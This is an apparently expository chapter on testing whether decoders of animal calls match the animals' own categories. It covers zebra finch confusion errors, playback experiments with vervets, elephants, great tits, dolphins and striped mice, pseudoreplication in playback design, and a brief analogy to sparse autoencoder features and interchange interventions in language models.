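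A biologist who sorts finch calls by ear could easily overrate pitch, because people may rely on it more than finches do. *Divergent processing strategies for auditory sequence recognition in humans and zebra finches* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 23 zebra finches and 272 people learned two short sequences of tones and then classified altered versions. Each sequence had a pattern of pitch and a pattern of formants, the bands of emphasised frequencies that distinguish "ee" from "ah". People relied mainly on pitch, while the finches used both. When the researchers combined the pitch pattern of one sequence with the formant pattern of the other, the finches answered more or less at random. The sequences were artificial, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how finches hear their own calls.

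### Testing a whole repertoire on the birds

The most thorough test so far of whether animals share a decoder's categories also used zebra finches. Julie Elie, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had sorted their calls into about 11 types by sound and by what the birds did when they gave or heard them. *Categorical and semantic perception of the meaning of call types* (Elie, de Witasse-Thezy et al., 2025) then tested whether the birds made the same distinctions.

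In each test, a finch heard eleven types of call in random order, only one of which was rewarded. The finch got seeds if it let a rewarded call play to the end, and it could peck a button to skip an unrewarded one. A bird that wants to eat quickly will skip every call it thinks is unrewarded, so its pecks show how it has classified the calls. Salis and colleagues point out that this works even for calls with no visible effect. A bird that understands a resting call may just go on resting, so an observer can't tell from its behavior whether it understood.

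The calls came from a collection of about 8,000, made by more than 30 birds, so the finches could not easily succeed by memorising recordings. According to *Zebra finches reveal a new level of vocal intelligence* (2025), a popular account of the study, 12 birds completed 73,329 trials and did better than chance on every call type. When the researchers reversed the rule for new callers, the birds kept to the old rule at first and changed only slowly. This suggests that they had learned to link food with a type of call rather than with particular callers.

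A finch that learns to tell two call types apart for a seed reward can hear the difference between them, but it may ignore that difference in the wild. Animals can learn distinctions that play no part in their lives, as pigeons did when they learned to tell Monets from Picassos. The finches' success alone is therefore not enough to support what Elie told Sanders, that the birds had in effect agreed with the human catalogue.

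The mistakes are better evidence, because nobody trained the birds to make them. Elie and colleagues found that the birds confused call types used in similar situations more often than the similarity of the sounds would predict. Sanders gives the example of two calls finches use to keep in touch, a soft "tet" when they are close together and a loud distance call when they have lost sight of each other. The birds sometimes confused these calls, though they sound quite different, but seldom confused the tet with the similar-sounding alarm call, "thuk".

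### Reading a confusion matrix

A table of such mistakes is called a *confusion matrix*. The one below uses invented numbers for three of the call types. Each entry is the percentage of calls that the birds let play to the end, so entries on the diagonal are correct responses and all others are errors.

| Rewarded call | Tet played | Distance call played | Thuk played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tet | 90 | 22 | 8 |
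| Distance call | 18 | 92 | 4 |
| Thuk | 10 | 6 | 88 |

To compare these errors with the sounds, average the two entries for each pair and set them beside an acoustic distance, here on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1:

| Pair | Acoustic distance | Average error | Similar use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tet and thuk | 0.2 | 9% | No |
| Tet and distance call | 0.8 | 20% | Yes |
| Distance call and thuk | 0.8 | 5% | No |

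If only sound mattered, the birds would confuse the tet most often with the thuk, and they would make equally many errors on the two pairs with a distance of 0.8. In the invented data, the thuk is not the call they most often confuse with the tet, and they make four times as many errors on the 0.8 pair that shares a use as on the one that doesn't.

The full matrix also helps to rule out the possibility that finches simply like listening to distance calls. If they let these calls play whatever the rewarded call was, the whole column for distance calls would be high, but the figure is 22% when the tet is rewarded and 6% when the thuk is.

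With 11 call types there are 55 pairs, and a researcher can estimate how many errors to expect at each distance:

$$\text{excess}_{ij}=e_{ij}-f(d_{ij})$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the error rate for call types $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is their acoustic distance, and $f$ is the typical error rate at that distance. The statistical test checks whether the excess is larger for pairs with a similar use. As with the bonobo calls, the pairs are not independent, so the test has to shuffle the use labels between call types and not between pairs.

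The weak point is $d$, because if the acoustic measurements miss something that finches hear, an excess could still come from sound. Tonality is one candidate. *Sparse ensemble neural code for a complete vocal repertoire* (Robotka, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes both the tet and the distance call as strongly tonal, while some other calls are noisy. A finch that paid special attention to tonality might confuse the two contact calls for that reason alone.

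The same paper offers some evidence against the acoustic explanation. Robotka and colleagues recorded from neurons in the finches' auditory forebrain and tried to identify the call types from the activity of up to 20 neurons at a time. Their decoder often confused the thuk with the tet, as an earlier decoder based on sound alone had done. Confusing the tet with the distance call was not among its most frequent errors. Both decoders' errors therefore placed the thuk closer to the tet than the birds' behaviour apparently did. Both decoders came from the same laboratory as the behavioural study, and 20 neurons are a tiny sample, but the acoustic explanation must now account for the neural results too.

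Many other pairs of calls can't show whether receivers confuse calls because they sound alike or because they share a meaning. Distress and aggressive calls, for example, both occur in conflicts and also grade into each other acoustically, so either explanation would fit if receivers confused them. The evidence for shared meaning rests on pairs like the tet and the distance call, for which similarity in sound and similarity in use predict different results.

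### Meaning or learned association

Elie regards the errors as proof that finches have a mental representation of what the calls mean. She argues that without one, they would have no reason to confuse calls within the same group. Frédéric Theunissen, the senior author, told Sanders that the study had shown indirectly that birds understand what they are saying.

The errors could also come from what learning theorists call *acquired equivalence*: animals often start to treat two signals as more alike after both have repeatedly led to the same outcome. A finch hears tets and distance calls from the same partner throughout its life, and both tend to precede the partner's answer or return. If the tet then starts to bring seeds, some of what the bird learns about it may carry over to the distance call. This would produce the same errors even if the bird had no idea of "contact".

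Whether this is a rival explanation depends on how "meaning" is defined. If a call's meaning to a listener is what it leads the listener to expect, two calls can come to share a meaning through acquired equivalence. If meaning requires the bird to think of something, such as an absent partner, the errors are compatible with meaning but don't establish it. There is good support for the weaker conclusion that finches group their calls partly by use, and that these groups resemble the ones biologists drew up from watching the birds. That conclusion matters most for validating a decoder.

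### Features as categories from outside

Sparse autoencoder features are also categories that come from an outside method, and they may not match the distinctions that later layers depend on. As with the goose calls, researchers can start by checking whether repeated analyses agree.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random numbers that training started from (the *seed*). They looked for features that matched across the dictionaries. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. An older autoencoder design was more stable than the newer one that many researchers preferred. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break down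 activations but should not be read as a complete list of the features a model really uses.

Agreement between training runs can be much higher. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) chose the autoencoder's design and training carefully and reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different runs, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries (*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*). This average can't be compared directly with a share of matching features, but it indicates that some of the disagreement comes from how researchers train autoencoders.

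Dictionary size also affects the categories, much as the number of clusters did for the geese. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether "Einstein" is one category or several may have no correct answer until someone specifies which later computation receives it.

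Stability alone does not show whether a feature is real. The goose clusters based on the neural network's code were among the most stable, numbering two to five in every analysis, partly because they always merged the same types. Two dictionaries may disagree because each has found a different subset of many real features. A feature that appears under every seed is less likely to be an accident of training, but later layers may still not use it.

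### Swapping activations the decoder calls equivalent

In a network, researchers can test the receiver directly, without training it with seeds. During a run, they replace one activation with another that the decoder puts in the same category, and check whether the output stays the same. This is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching that tests a specific claim about what an activation stands for. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple description of a computation correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a complicated one.

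Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a decoder reads a certain activation as the sum of the first two. The decoder returns 9 for both 4 + 5 + 1 and 2 + 7 + 6. If later computation treats these two activations alike, replacing the first run's activation with the second's should leave the first run's answer at 10. Replacing it with the activation from 3 + 3 + 6, which the decoder reads as 6, should change the answer to 7.

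In general, let $h(a)$ be the activation on input $a$, $r(a)$ everything else that the later computation receives in that run, and $g$ the later computation. The effect of bringing in the activation from input $b$ is

$$\Delta(a,b)=D\big(g(h(a),r(a)),\;g(h(b),r(a))\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. If the decoder's categories match the receiver's, $\Delta$ should be small when $a$ and $b$ belong to the same category, and large when they belong to different categories and the task depends on which. Both halves are necessary. Swapping an activation that no later computation reads would never change the output, so any decoder whatever would pass a test that used only swaps within categories.

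Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the networks with a logical procedure that builds the answer from parts of the sentences. In a network based on the language model BERT, some activations behaved like the corresponding steps of the procedure when interchanged. They found no such match in a simpler network.

The method can fail much as powerful probes do. Researchers often don't know where in an activation a category is stored, so they train a second procedure to find it. When *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) let that search use arbitrarily complicated transformations, the search reached a perfect score on language models with random parameters, which could not do the task. A good interchange score is therefore evidence about the network only if the search is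 simple enough to fail on a network with random parameters.

The finch experiment suggests another use of interchange, proposed here. Researchers could take a few hundred sparse autoencoder features and, in texts where one is active, replace it with another at the same strength. They could record how much each replacement changes the model's next-word predictions in a table like the finches' confusion matrix, with small changes corresponding to frequent errors. They could then compare the table with the angles between the features, which correspond to acoustic distance. Features that point in quite different directions but can replace each other with little effect would be like the tet and the distance call. Features that point in similar directions but have very different effects would be like the tet and the thuk.

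The table would depend on the texts. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" might make little difference to a story about a meeting, but it should change the next word after "The day after tomorrow is". Averaging over both texts would make the two features look moderately similar, which is wrong for each text. Researchers would therefore need a separate table for each task, and two features could share a category in one table but not in another.

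## Playback experiments: how they work and what they have shown

A vervet monkey that climbs a tree after a leopard alarm may be reacting to the call, to the leopard, or to the sight of the caller running. These nearly always occur together, so watching more encounters won't show which one made the monkey climb. In a playback experiment, a researcher hides a loudspeaker, waits until no leopard is nearby, plays a recording of the call and watches. If the monkeys still climb, the call alone is enough to make them climb.

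Playback is the central test of a decoder because it separates a signal from its usual cause. Classifiers can show that calls differ between contexts, and the zebra finches at the feeder sorted calls by type to get seeds. Playback shows whether untrained animals act differently because of the sound.

The test needs a comparison, since an animal may react to any sudden noise from a bush. If $R_i(s)$ is the response of animal $i$ to sound $s$, the quantity of interest is the average difference

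$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R_i(s_i)-R_i(c_i)\big]$$

where $s_i$ is the test sound for that animal and $c_i$ is the control sound. What a difference means depends on the control. If the control is silence, the animals may simply have noticed a noise. If it is another call of the same type from the same caller, they must have picked up something more specific.

### Running a trial

Researchers start by choosing recordings whose circumstances they know. Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024), in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, needed calls for which they knew both the caller and the addressee. They accepted an elephant as the addressee of a long-distance call if she was the only adult in the family away from the caller, or the only one who answered. Researchers also need many different recordings, because animals may react to a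 quirk of one recording, a problem discussed in the next section.

The control should match the test sound in everything except the property under test. *Ultrasonic signals support a large-scale communication landscape in wild mice* (Perrier, Lego and colleagues, 2025) used bursts of noise with the same frequency range, average length and spacing as the calls of wild African striped mice. Researchers can get a closer match by editing a real call. *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling* altered one elephant's call to make the caller seem anywhere from 15 to 55 years old.

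The loudspeaker has to be somewhere the caller could plausibly be. An elephant that hears her sister's call from behind a bush while her sister is standing next to her may react to the mismatch. Pardo and colleagues therefore played a call only when the original caller was out of the listener's sight and more than 180 metres away. When they knew where the caller was, they put the loudspeaker in roughly that direction, about 50 metres from the listener, and they hid it under camouflage netting or in a car. Perrier and colleagues played a group's own calls only when the recorded mouse was absent, so that no mouse heard itself.

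Researchers should decide before the first trial which response will count. An elephant may approach, call back, raise her head or spread her ears, and a team that measures all of these can easily find a difference by chance. With five independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. *Pre-registration*, publishing the planned measure and analysis in advance, prevents researchers from choosing the measure after seeing the results.

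Finally, someone scores the video without knowing which sound the animal heard. Deciding whether an elephant has "approached" takes judgement, and the Clever Hans case showed how easily an honest observer's expectations can affect the result. Pardo's team did not learn which trials were tests until they had scored every trial.

### Habituation and recovery

Animals gradually stop reacting to a sound that has no consequences. This *habituation* is usually a problem for playback experiments. Female laboratory mice approached a speaker the first time it played male courtship song, but playing the song again two or three days later had no effect, according to *Ultrasonic vocalizations in mouse models for speech and socio-cognitive disorders*. Pardo and colleagues waited at least a week, and about a month on average, between trials with the same elephant.

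Researchers can also use habituation by playing one call until the animal hardly reacts, then playing a different one. If the animal responds again, which is called *recovery*, it has noticed a difference. If its response stays low, it may be treating the two calls as the same message.

This design could help with the greylag geese, whose alarm calls software often mistook for departure calls. Suppose a goose raises her head for 20 seconds at the first departure call and for 4 seconds at the tenth. The researcher then plays an alarm call from the same caller, and she raises her head for 18 seconds:

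$$\text{recovery}=\frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{last}}}{r_{\text{first}}-r_{\text{last}}}=\frac{18-4}{20-4}\approx 0.88$$

A value near 1 means she treats the alarm call as something new. A value near 0 could indicate that both calls mean the same thing to her, or that she has stopped paying attention to the loudspeaker. To find out which, the researcher can finish by playing a sound that should certainly matter to her. A strong response means she was still listening.

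Recovery is ambiguous too, because the goose may have noticed only that the sound changed. The most informative pairs of calls therefore sound different but have a similar use, like the finches' tet and distance call. If habituation carries over from one to the other, similarity of sound can't explain it.

A related field experiment in Ivory Coast tested Diana monkeys, which often travel with Campbell's monkeys and react to the Campbell's eagle and leopard alarms as if the predator were present. The researchers played them one of these alarms and then, after a pause, the sound of an eagle or a leopard. The Diana monkeys reacted much less to the predator's sound when the alarm had been for that predator than when it had been for the other one. A monkey's alarm call sounds little like an eagle's shriek, so they were probably responding to what both sounds indicate.

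### Vervet alarms without a predator

Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980), in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, played recorded alarm calls to vervet monkeys when no predator was present and there was no fleeing caller to copy. The monkeys ran into trees for leopard alarms, looked up for eagle alarms and looked down for snake alarms.

The three alarm calls also served as controls for one another. If they had signaled only general danger, the monkeys should have searched for it in the same way each time, instead of looking up after one recording and down after another.

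The experiment does not show whether a call describes the predator or tells the listener what to do, which the later section on meaning discusses. It also does not show whether vervets distinguish eagle alarms from fight calls, many of which the classifier in Price and colleagues' acoustic analysis put in the eagle category, because Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler compared alarms only with other alarms. To test this, researchers would have to play vervets eagle alarms and the most similar fight calls, and see whether they look up for both.

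The vervet result has also proved hard to generalise. Forty years later, Snowdon noted that researchers had found clear evidence of predator-specific alarms in only a few other species.

### Calls addressed to one elephant

The vervet experiment compared different types of call, while the elephant study looked for a much smaller difference, between calls of the same type that one elephant gives to different companions. According to Neme (2024) in National Geographic, the idea came from field observations by the biologist Joyce Poole, who had noticed that sometimes many elephants answered a call and sometimes only one did. She suspected that callers could direct a call to a particular individual.

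Pardo and colleagues first looked for information about the addressee in 469 rumbles, the low calls that elephants use most. The calls came from 101 callers and went to 117 addressees. A classifier identified the right addressee for 27.5% of the 437 calls with a known caller. Chance accuracy was much higher than one in 117 because the calls were unevenly spread across addressees, with 40 going to one elephant. To estimate chance accuracy, the researchers shuffled the acoustic measurements and retrained the classifier 10,000 times.

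| Calls tested | Correct | Correct after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| All 437 calls | 27.5% | 8.0% |
| 95 calls more like the addressee's own voice than usual for that caller | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| 141 calls less like the addressee's own voice than usual for that caller | 32.6% | 17.9% |
| All 437 calls, with each caller–addressee pair kept out of training | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The second and third rows report a test for imitation. Dolphins address each other by copying the other animal's whistle, and elephants might similarly imitate the addressee's voice. If they did, the classifier should have failed on calls that were less like the addressee's voice than usual, but it beat chance on those too.

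The last row shows that a classifier trained on one caller's calls couldn't identify the addressees of another's. This is a problem for the comparison with human names, since people generally use the same name for the same person. Calls from different callers to the same elephant were only very slightly more alike than calls to different elephants. Pardo and colleagues think that callers may share labels only partly, or that the dataset may have had too few calls per addressee for the classifier to find a shared label.

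The last row also suggests a simpler explanation for the 27.5%. The classifier might have recognised the caller's voice and guessed the companion she called most. To rule this out, Pardo and colleagues compared calls by the same caller and found that calls to the same addressee were more alike than calls to different addressees of the same age class and kinship. They adjusted for behavioural context and for whether the calls came from the same day. However, rumbles given seconds apart may be alike for other reasons, as with calls from a single bat quarrel, and adjusting for the day would not remove that similarity.

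The playback experiment avoids this problem. Seventeen elephants took part in 34 trials. Nearly all heard one call originally addressed to them (the test) and one that the same caller had addressed to another elephant (the control), so the caller's voice and her relationship to the listener were the same in both trials. Most recordings were the test call for one elephant and the control for another, so an unusually urgent recording would have increased the response in both conditions.

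The elephants approached and called back sooner after test calls, which were addressed to them, than after controls. At any given moment, an elephant that had not yet approached was about nine times as likely to do so after a test call as after a control. The elephants also gave about 2.4 times as many calls after test calls. One elephant called eight times and approached after the test call, but called once and stayed where she was after the control. Another clearly did the opposite. Neither measure of vigilance differed significantly between test and control calls.

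Pardo and colleagues did not correct for testing five measures. A strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. The differences in time to approach ($p = 0.009$) and time to call ($p = 0.005$) would still be significant, the first narrowly.

Kurt Hammerschmidt, a specialist in vocal communication at the German Centre for Primate Studies, found no evidence of name-like calls in the study. He argued that a good classifier in this kind of work beats chance by a factor of at least four to ten, whereas the study's classifier beat it by a factor of about 3.4. This is a fair objection to the word "name", because names are usually easy to tell apart. It is less persuasive as an argument that the calls carry no information about the addressee, because that information could be faint. He also read the study's graph as showing that only 3 of the 17 elephants called more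 in the test trials, which is a good reason to want a larger experiment.

Another complication is that, for some recordings, the researchers counted an elephant as the addressee because she alone had answered. If she responds again when a speaker plays the call, something in the sound affects her more than a call to another elephant does, but the caller may not have had her in mind. Playback can test only how the receiver responds to a signal. Here it supports the claim that some rumbles contain something specific to one listener much more strongly than it supports the claim that elephants have names.

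### Reversing a tit's call

Japanese great tits, which are small songbirds, give a string of A, B and C notes when they encounter predators and a string of D notes to summon other tits, for example when a bird arrives at the nest without its mate. When they mob a predator, they often join the two into ABC–D. In *Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls*, Suzuki, Wheatcroft and Griesser (2016) tested whether listeners get both messages from the combination.

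In their first experiment, 21 nesting tits each heard ABC, D, ABC–D and background noise for 90 seconds at a time. Each bird heard a different set of recordings, and the three calls in each set were made from the notes of a single unfamiliar tit. The researchers counted how often a bird turned its head from side to side to scan for danger, and noted whether it came within two metres of the speaker.

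The tits scanned more when they heard ABC than when they heard D or noise, and approached more often when they heard D than when they heard ABC or noise. When they heard ABC–D, they did both. But they might have been reacting to the warning (ABC) and then to the summons (D), rather than to a combined message.

The second experiment tested that explanation. Suzuki and colleagues moved the D notes to the front to make D–ABC, without changing the notes or pauses. They also left at least 1.6 seconds between calls, so that the end of one D–ABC and the start of the next would not sound like ABC–D. Seventeen tits heard the natural order and another 17 heard the reversed one. Those that heard the reversed call scanned less and rarely approached. The order should have made little difference if the birds were reacting to each part separately.

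Reversal is a strong control because it keeps the same notes, but it also makes the call unfamiliar to tits, since D–ABC is an artificial sequence. The birds may have learned ABC–D as a single fixed signal for mobbing and found the reversed version strange. This would explain why few approached when they heard D–ABC, even though D alone had attracted them in the first experiment.

*Call combinations in birds and the evolution of compositional syntax*, a 2018 review by the same researchers, describes their follow-up test of the fixed-signal explanation, in which they replaced the D notes with the recruitment call of the willow tit, a related species. Great tits had no reason to have learned this mixture as a fixed signal, yet they scanned and approached when the willow tit's call came second, and responded much less when it came first. This result makes the fixed-signal explanation less likely.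 *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* describes the continuing dispute over whether the birds' behaviour amounts to syntax.

The scoring was also more open to bias than in the elephant study. An observer 10 to 15 metres from the birds dictated the head turns and approaches into a recorder during the playback, and could presumably hear which call was playing. This matters more for the count of quick head turns than for approaches to within two metres, which leave little room for judgement.

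### Whistles that dolphins answer

Each bottlenose dolphin develops its own *signature whistle*, which makes up about half of its whistles, according to the University of St Andrews' *Dolphins respond to individual names* (2013). Dolphins also copy the signature whistles of close relatives and companions. They might do this to get a particular dolphin's attention. If so, a dolphin should respond to a copy of its own whistle.

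King and Janik (2013), in *Bottlenose dolphins can use learned vocal labels to address each other*, played whistles to wild dolphins off the east coast of Scotland. The dolphins called back when they heard copies of their own signature whistles, usually with the same whistle, according to Cynthia Graber's report on the study for Scientific American. They responded only twice to the whistles of familiar dolphins, and never to those of an unfamiliar one.

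The familiar whistles show that dolphins don't call back to every whistle they know, and the unfamiliar one shows that they don't call back to just any new whistle. But a dolphin's own whistle is also the one it knows best, so the dolphins in the Scottish experiment could have been matching a very familiar sound without taking it as a call to themselves. *Recognition of Frequency Modulated Whistle-Like Sounds by a Bottlenose Dolphin* raises a similar objection to earlier experiments, in which dolphins turned towards the whistles of animals they knew better. Those dolphins might have been distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar sounds without knowing who had whistled. In the Scottish experiment, dolphins responded much less to a companion's whistle than to their own, which counts against a simple effect of familiarity but does not rule out a special response to one's own whistle.

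Dolphins also give many whistles that are not signatures. The 2025 version of *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types*, by Laela Sayigh and colleagues, describes 22 types shared by several animals in a community of 170 off Florida. At least 25 dolphins used the type called NSWA, and at least 35 used NSWB. The researchers played these whistles to free-swimming dolphins and filmed them with drones. *Scientists have almost cracked the secret language of animals*, in BBC Science Focus, reports that NSWA made dolphins swim away and NSWB made them come closer. Sayigh thinks NSWA is an alarm and NSWB is a kind of "what?".

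The opposite reactions show that dolphins were not simply avoiding or investigating any whistle from an underwater speaker. The evidence is stronger for the alarm meaning than for "what?". Dolphins would be expected to swim away after an alarm, but they might approach a whistle because it means "what?", because it means "come here", or because it is an odd sound to hear at that moment. In a 2024 version of the paper, Sayigh, Janik and colleagues noted that the target dolphin answered with NSWB in two playback trials. That would fit a whistle given in response to something unexpected, but two trials are very few.

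### Strangers and neighbours among striped mice

African striped mice live in family groups in the semi-desert of South Africa and make ultrasonic calls that fade into background noise within about two metres. Perrier and colleagues recorded these calls near three nests and trained a neural network to identify which group each call came from. Its accuracy was 74.9%, against 33% by chance, and fell to chance when it received only background noise. But the test calls came from the same 24 mice as the training calls, so the network may have learned individual voices instead of a sound shared by each group.

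In the playback experiment, 23 mice from the three groups heard one-minute sequences while they sat in the morning sun. Each sequence contained calls from the mouse's own group, a neighbouring group or strangers, or just noise. Strangers' calls sent mice back into the nest bush in 40% of trials and increased the time they spent watching their surroundings by about 19 seconds. Neighbours' calls increased this time by about 11 seconds but did not make mice retreat. The mice showed no clear change after their own group's calls or after noise.

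The mice reacted most strongly to strangers' calls, but this result is harder to interpret. Perrier and colleagues recorded the strangers in captivity, with each mouse alone in an acoustic chamber, and recorded the other calls in the wild. The listening mice might therefore have reacted to some effect of isolation or captivity on the calls. Perrier and colleagues consider this unlikely because the captive mice showed no obvious stress and their calls had no distinctive acoustic features that the researchers could find.

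The neighbour condition avoids this problem. The same field recordings served as "own group" for the mice that had made them and as "neighbour" for the group next door, much as the elephant recordings did. A recording that was alarming in itself should have affected both groups. The mice could still have recognised individual companions, as the network may have done. Three groups are also a small sample, and only six of the 57 trials used the noise control.

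The mice's vigilance increased most when they heard strangers' calls and did not clearly increase when they heard calls from their own group. Dallas Express' *Can AI Reveal What Wild Animals Are Saying?* wrongly reported that familiar calls made the mice more vigilant.

### From one setting to another

A well-controlled positive result supports the conclusion that, in the tested setting, the signal was enough to change the listeners' behaviour even when the signal's usual cause was absent. The call may not be necessary, since a vervet may also climb a tree when it sees a leopard but hears no call. Other calls may have the same effect, and the caller may not have intended any effect.

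The elephant playbacks, for example, consisted almost entirely of long-distance contact calls. The classifier had done about as well on calls that females gave while caring for calves, but nobody played those calls to the calves, so the experiment does not show whether calves respond to them.

Playback results can change with the setting, as studies of mouse courtship song show. Hammerschmidt, Radyushkin and colleagues (2009), in *Female mice respond to male ultrasonic ‘songs’ with approach behaviour*, found that females approached a speaker playing male song but not one playing artificial whistles. To the researchers' surprise, females did not approach the calls of isolated pups either. One such test doesn't show that a call has no function, and pup calls may still matter to a mother with a litter nearby. Peng, Zani and colleagues (2026) ran a playback study of wild house mice in a Y-shaped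 maze, in which an animal chooses between two arms, and reported the result in their title, *Courtship vocalizations of male mice do not always attract females*. Both results can be true if the song attracts some females in some circumstances, but a decoder's label of "come here", based on the first experiment alone, would have been too broad.

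## How playback experiments go wrong

In *Design of Song Playback Experiments* (1986), Donald Kroodsma invented a bad experiment by combining designs from several recent publications. In it, he studies blue-winged warblers, North American songbirds whose males have two songs, one much the same everywhere and one that varies from place to place. He records one example of each song in Amherst, Massachusetts, and one of each in Millbrook, New York. He plays the two versions of the variable song from two speakers to ten Amherst males, and calls out each bird's position to an assistant. After three weeks and 20 trials, the difference in response becomes statistically significant, so he stops. He then runs 20 trials with the uniform song, finds no difference, and concludes that warblers recognise local dialects only in the variable song.

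The data don't support that conclusion. Kroodsma judged where the birds were himself, and he knew which result would be most exciting. Running 20 trials on ten birds gives a sample of ten. Stopping as soon as a result is significant makes a false positive more likely. He played the uniform song later in the season, when the birds may have lost interest. The Millbrook version of the variable song might be unattractive to warblers everywhere, which Kroodsma could have checked by playing both versions in Millbrook. And because he had only one recording of each song from each place, the birds may have been responding to background noise or to a quirk of one recording.

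### Sixty trials from three recordings

Treating trials that share a recording or an animal as independent is *pseudoreplication*, a term Hurlbert (1984) brought into use in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. This error makes the evidence look stronger than it is, by an amount that can be calculated with a standard formula.

Suppose researchers run $N$ trials and use each recording in $k$ of them. Let $r$ be the correlation between responses in trials that share a recording. If $r=0.5$, half of the variation in response comes from which recording the animal heard. With $\sigma^2$ as the variance of a single response, the variance of the average response is

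$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\big[1+(k-1)r\big]$$

For independent trials it would be $\sigma^2/N$. The number of independent trials that would give the same precision is therefore

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With 60 trials, three recordings and a correlation of 0.5, each recording appears in 20 trials, so

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{60}{1+19\times 0.5}=\frac{60}{10.5}\approx 5.7$$

The 60 trials carry about as much information as six independent ones. If the type of call had no effect on average, a test that treated all 60 as independent would still find a "significant" effect more than half the time, instead of 5% of the time. Running more trials barely helps, because even 600 trials with the same three recordings would be worth just under six. More recordings help a great deal:

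| Recordings | Trials with each | Effective number of trials ($r=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 6 | 17.1 |
| 30 | 2 | 40 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 |

The 60 trials are still good evidence about those three recordings. The trouble starts when researchers generalise to the whole type of call.

Separate studies can also share a recording, which makes their results less independent than they look. In 1971, one team reported that gray whales off California turned back when they heard killer whale calls, and another reported that belugas in an Alaskan river avoided the calls too. Deecke (2006), in *Studying Marine Mammal Cognition in the Wild*, notes that both teams used the same recordings, and that the callers belonged to a population of killer whales that eats only fish. In Deecke's experiment, harbour seals ignored the calls of local fish-eating killer whales but reacted strongly to those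 of unfamiliar fish-eaters. The gray whales and belugas may likewise have feared any killer whale they didn't know, or they may have reacted to some other feature of the recordings. The belugas had also responded to artificial pulsed tones in two preliminary trials.

Kroodsma pressed his criticism in 1989 and debated it in print with Clive Catchpole and William Searcy, who also studied birdsong. All three were then among the 17 people who signed a consensus statement, McGregor, Catchpole and colleagues' *Design of Playback Experiments* (1992). Its central point was that recordings differ within a call type as well as between types, so animals may respond differently to two recordings for reasons unrelated to call type.

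Researchers agreed on the principle but were slow to change their practice. *Pseudoreplication in playback experiments, revisited a decade later* (Kroodsma, Byers and colleagues, 2001) surveyed playback studies of land animals and, according to Deecke, found that 75% had not truly replicated their treatments. Deecke found the same fault in 25 of 42 studies of marine mammals. Fifteen of the other 17 were on topics where it seldom arises. For example, to test whether a seal recognises her own pup's call, researchers need a different recording for each mother.

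Schank and Koehnle disagreed with the consensus in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, arguing that shared sources are not always a problem and that critics should judge each design on its merits. The formula partly supports them, since 60 trials count as 60 independent trials if $r$ is zero. But researchers can't estimate $r$ from a single recording, and can estimate it only roughly from three.

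### Unnatural sounds

McGregor (2000), in *Playback experiments*, considered pseudoreplication much easier to identify than mistakes in carrying out an experiment. One such mistake is playing a sound that differs from the real signal in a way that matters to the animal.

In 1964, two researchers lowered a speaker through the Antarctic ice and played Weddell seals the calls of their own species. According to Deecke, poor-quality playbacks provoked aggression but no calls, while better ones made the seals call back. Researchers with only the poor recordings might have labelled the calls as threats.

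Volume may also affect how animals respond. Two teams in Hawaii played humpback whales the sounds of groups in which males were fighting. In one study, 55% of the whales rushed towards the speaker. In the other, whose speaker was 8 decibels louder, only 8% did. Deecke suggests volume as a possible reason. The second team also played feeding calls from Alaska, which drew more fast approaches than any other sound. Humpbacks would not normally hear feeding calls on their Hawaiian breeding grounds, so the result doesn't show how they respond to the calls in Alaska.

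Artificial sounds can reduce pseudoreplication, but they may be less natural. *Rapid song divergence leads to discordance between genetic distance and phenotypic characters* describes playing synthetic songs to tinkerbirds, small African birds, using the average pitch and rate of each subspecies' recordings. Averaging removes the quirks of individual recordings and suits a test of whether pitch and rate matter, but an average song may lack something that real songs share. A study of captive meerkats, *Discrimination of Acoustic Stimuli and Maintenance of Graded Alarm Call Structure* (2021), used recorded alarm calls but arranged them in a new random sequence for each trial. Rosenthal (2019), in *The use of playbacks in behavioral experiments*, treats good sampling and faithful reproduction as separate requirements.

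### Looks and approaches

Many playback studies of primates measure how long an animal looks towards the speaker. A look shows that the animal detected the sound, but the length of the look is harder to interpret. *Bioacoustic Field Research* (Fischer, Noser and Hammerschmidt, 2013) explains that animals look longer both at things that matter to them and at things that surprise them. Rhesus monkeys, for example, looked longer when they heard relatives than when they heard other group members, although relatives' voices are not new to them.

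A well-chosen control can separate the two explanations. Dominant female baboons often grunt when they approach a lower-ranking mother, who may answer with a fearful bark. Researchers played a sequence in which a low-ranking female grunted and a high-ranking female answered with a fearful bark. The control added grunts from a third female who outranked both, which gave the frightened female a reason to bark. The baboons responded more strongly to the version without the third female. Since the control included all the calls in the original sequence, the baboons were probably reacting to the apparent reversal of rank.

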